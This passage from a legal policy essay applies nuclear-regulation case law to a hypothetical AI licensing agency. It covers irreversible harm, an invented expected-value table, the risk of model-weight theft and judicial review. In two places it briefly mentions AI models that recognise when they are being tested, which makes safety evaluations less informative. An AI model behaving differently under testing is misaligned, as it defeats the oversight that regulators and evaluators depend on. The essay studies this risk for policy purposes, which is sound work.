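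The developer could still lose. In the supply-chain case, the D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's judgment against Anthropic. National security probably helped the government, and courts might not defer as much to an ordinary licensing agency.

### Should irreversible harm change the standard?

The best argument for closer review is that judges in the nuclear cases could count on the regulator being able to stop later. Brennan let construction of the Detroit breeder reactor go ahead partly because the AEC could still refuse an operating licence. O'Connor could rely on the NRC's promise to stop licensing if it lost confidence in waste disposal. The ability to stop later is much less reassuring if the first serious mistake with AI might be permanent.

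In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an irreversible choice gives up the chance to act on what people learn later, and that this loss should count against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI model has a 99% chance of being safe and bringing benefits of $10 billion a year for five years, and a 1% chance of being dangerous, in which case it would bring no benefits and do $2 trillion of harm. Another year of testing would show which it is. The table gives the expected value of licensing the model now and of waiting.

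| | License now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can stop the harm once it begins | $29.5 billion | $39.6 billion |
| The agency can withdraw the model after a tenth of the harm | $47.5 billion | $39.6 billion |

In the first row, licensing the model immediately passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting is worth $10.1 billion more. If the agency can withdraw the model after licensing it, licensing immediately is better. The advantage of waiting depends on learning something from the extra year of testing. If the agency learned nothing and licensed the model anyway, waiting would be worth only $19.6 billion. That outcome is more likely with models that recognise when they are being tested.

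There are good arguments against a stricter standard for irreversible harms. Delay can do irreversible harm too, for example if a patient dies before a model helps to find a treatment. Nearly anyone can describe a feared outcome as irreversible, and a judge who applied a stricter standard for that reason would still have to estimate how likely the outcome was. Nuclear waste was hardly reversible either. The Environmental Law Reporter noted that *Vermont Yankee* left room for extra procedures only in "extremely compelling circumstances", and the waste did not qualify. In the Three Mile Island case, the US Supreme Court also rejected the idea that a harm falls under NEPA because it is severe: "The gravity of harm does not change its character." But the Court was discussing which harms an agency must study, not how well it must study them.

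Free-speech law treats irreparable harm as special but demands strong proof. To stop a publication in advance, the government must show that it will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher recount how a federal judge in 1979 stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the subject. Mark and Scher warn that no clear precedent extends this reasoning to speculative risks, even existential ones. The *Progressive* case also illustrates the problem with copied AI model weights, since a court order is of little use once the information is out.

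Courts probably do not need a new standard. *State Farm* already requires an agency to consider every important aspect of a problem, and whether anyone can undo a mistake is surely one. A judge could ask the agency why it rejected a delay or a limited release without deciding how dangerous the model was. If the agency compared those options and explained its choice, the judge should uphold that choice. The agency should lose if it treated an irreversible decision as one it could later reverse.

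### A table with a zero for stolen weights

Suppose Congress passes an AI Licensing Act that creates an agency to license models. The agency may license a model only with reasonable assurance of adequate protection for the public, and it must publish the significant harms that each licence might cause. After taking written comments, it adopts a table of standard harms for use in every case. The table gives figures for fraud, hacking and other misuse through the developer's own service, but enters zero for theft of the model's weights. The agency explains that it requires strong security, that a theft is unlikely, and that its figures for ordinary misuse are deliberately too high.

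Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away many of its safeguards. In 2024 a RAND team led by Sella Nevo listed 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and concluded that no developer could yet reliably stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Hatz also cites Toby Ord's account of how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security.

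**Vermont Yankee.** If opponents wanted to cross-examine the official who vouched for the developers' security, a court would refuse to order it, because written comments satisfy the APA. The agency would still have to disclose the studies it relied on and answer serious criticisms, although it could probably keep some security details secret, as the NRC did at Diablo Canyon. The result would change if the Act gave opponents a right to cross-examine witnesses, because *Vermont Yankee* allows judges to enforce procedures that Congress requires.

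The agency has copied much of what the NRC did in *Baltimore Gas*. It has admitted its doubts and offset the zero it assigned to theft with overestimates elsewhere in the table. The offset is large enough if the overestimates at least equal the expected harm from theft. If a theft would do $30 billion of harm and the table overstates other misuse by $300 million, the overestimate covers a chance of theft of up to 1%. O'Connor warned judges not to magnify a single line of a larger table, so a court might well uphold this table if the agency had good reason to put the chance of theft below 1%.

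The agency's case is weaker than the NRC's in three respects. First, all reactors were to send their waste to one repository, whereas each developer guards its own weights, some better than others. In the Limerick case, Judge Becker refused to extend *Baltimore Gas* to a danger that differed from plant to plant. Second, thieves study the defences and adapt to them, unlike the meteorites and geological faults that could damage a repository. Third, the agency would certainly face a serious challenge to its prediction, which the NRC did not. If the agency had concealed its doubts about security, the precedent would count against it.

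The agency might argue that model weights have leaked before without disaster. Meta's first LLaMA model appeared on a public website in March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers, and no known catastrophe followed. In the 2012 storage ruling, Sentelle rejected much the same argument about leaking fuel pools, and a weak model's leak reveals little about the risk from a much stronger one. His reasoning would also require the agency to examine what a thief could do with the weights, unless the chance of theft was effectively zero. The RAND findings make it hard to claim that the chance is that low, so the table would probably fail.

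This is consistent with *Baltimore Gas*. The NRC's staff had modelled what would happen if water reached the buried waste, and found that the consequences would be small. The AI agency has only said that a theft is unlikely. If it also seriously studied what thieves could do, and found that the expected harm was small, it could probably keep the zero. Sentelle wrote that an agency would deserve considerable deference when it weighed probability against consequences, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the NRC's fuller study in 2016. Opponents would need to raise their objections during the comment period. In 2012 the court refused to consider a claim about property values because nobody had properly raised it with the NRC.

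**The Three Mile Island causal test.** Opponents who sued under NEPA instead of the new Act would probably lose, because the test requires harm to result from a change in the physical environment. Using a stolen model to empty bank accounts causes no such change, however large the losses. If someone used the model to help spread a disease, the harm would be physical, but the Third Circuit might hold that the criminal's actions broke the causal chain. The Ninth Circuit might disagree.

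The AI Licensing Act covers harm to the public in general, so it avoids part of this problem. A court would still have to limit how far the chain of causation extends, and Rehnquist wrote that judges should look to the policy behind a statute when they set that limit. The Act would probably not cover people made ill by worrying about a theft. The result would change if they complained about what a thief would do to them rather than their fear of it.

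A security researcher who commented on the table could probably challenge it if she sued in time. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the Supreme Court that a person may become a party to a rulemaking without being formally admitted. If she instead waited until the agency licensed a particular model, and only commented on that licence, she could not sue.

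That outcome depends on Congress having copied the Hobbs Act and given the right to sue to a "party aggrieved". If it wrote "person", as in the APA, she could challenge the licence without having been a party. She would still have to show an injury, which is difficult when the harm is a possible theft by unknown people. *Duke Power* suggests that neighbours of the data centre might rely on injuries unrelated to the theft, from its noise or water use, if they could show that the model would not run there without the licence.

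The Act plainly lets the agency license models and decide what protection is adequate. But under *Loper Bright*, judges would decide for themselves whether harm that "each licence might cause" includes harm done by someone who steals the model. The developer could argue that the licence covers only its own use of the model. The opponents have the better reading, since there would be no weights to steal if the agency had not allowed the developer to build the model.

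Without the new Act, the whole scheme would probably fail. If the Commerce Department adopted the same table under the Defense Production Act and used it to refuse licences, a court would ask where Congress had clearly granted that power, and the quality of the department's research on theft would make no difference.

### Competing proposals

One response is to give an AI agency as much freedom as possible, because the technology moves quickly. Mark and Scher describe the steps for an important federal rule. The White House can review the draft for up to 90 days, the public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90 days. Together these steps can take seven or eight months, or about a year if a complex rule needs 180 days of comments, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from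 White House review, and note that Congress could also waive public comment. Courts sometimes allow an agency to skip public comment for good cause, as they did for a rule on pilots' licences after the attacks of September 2001.

Exempting the agency from White House review would do little harm to the case for deference, and might make the agency more independent. Waiving comments is riskier. The comments and the agency's answers make up much of the record a judge reviews, so an agency that skips them to move faster might deserve less trust on each decision. One compromise would be to let the agency act at once but require it to take comments soon afterwards and revise the rule.

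Congress could also tell courts to accept the agency's reading of the statute it administers. Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI*, a newsletter article from July 2024, points out that *Loper Bright* interpreted the APA, not the Constitution, so Congress may write *Chevron* deference into a new law. The article does not recommend this, on the grounds that courts should resolve statutory ambiguities even when they are highly technical. The nuclear cases support that view to some extent. In *Calvert Cliffs*, judges needed no knowledge of physics to overrule the AEC's reading of NEPA.

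Others favour closer review of an agency's reasoning. Elliott's proposal and Harvard's, both written about agencies in general, would suit AI well. A court could ask who ran the safety tests, whether the agency's own specialists agreed with the conclusion, and how they allowed for models that detect a test. None of these questions requires the judge to predict what the model will do. The main drawback is delay. A developer's lawyers and the model's opponents would also search a long evaluation for faults.

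The remaining option is to leave the choice to elected politicians. O'Connor wrote in 1983 that how far the country should rely on nuclear power was a matter for Congress, the agencies it had empowered, the state legislatures and "ultimately, the populace as a whole". In the Three Mile Island case, Rehnquist said that whether a technology's gains are worth its risks is a question of public policy. This reasoning is persuasive about how much danger from AI people should accept, but less helpful for deciding whether a particular model is dangerous. A legislature cannot vote on each model, and the German judges in the Kalkar case had good reason to think that fixed technical limits soon go out of date.

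In her *Loper Bright* dissent, Justice Kagan asked, "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?", and predicted that courts would play a commanding role in the answer. Hyperdimensional raises the concern that officials will instead avoid courts altogether by pressing developers informally. For example, an official might email a company to suggest that it postpone a model until after an election. The company would probably be the only one able to sue, and it might prefer to keep the government happy. Every nuclear case began with a formal decision that somebody could challenge, whereas such an email would give a court very little to review.
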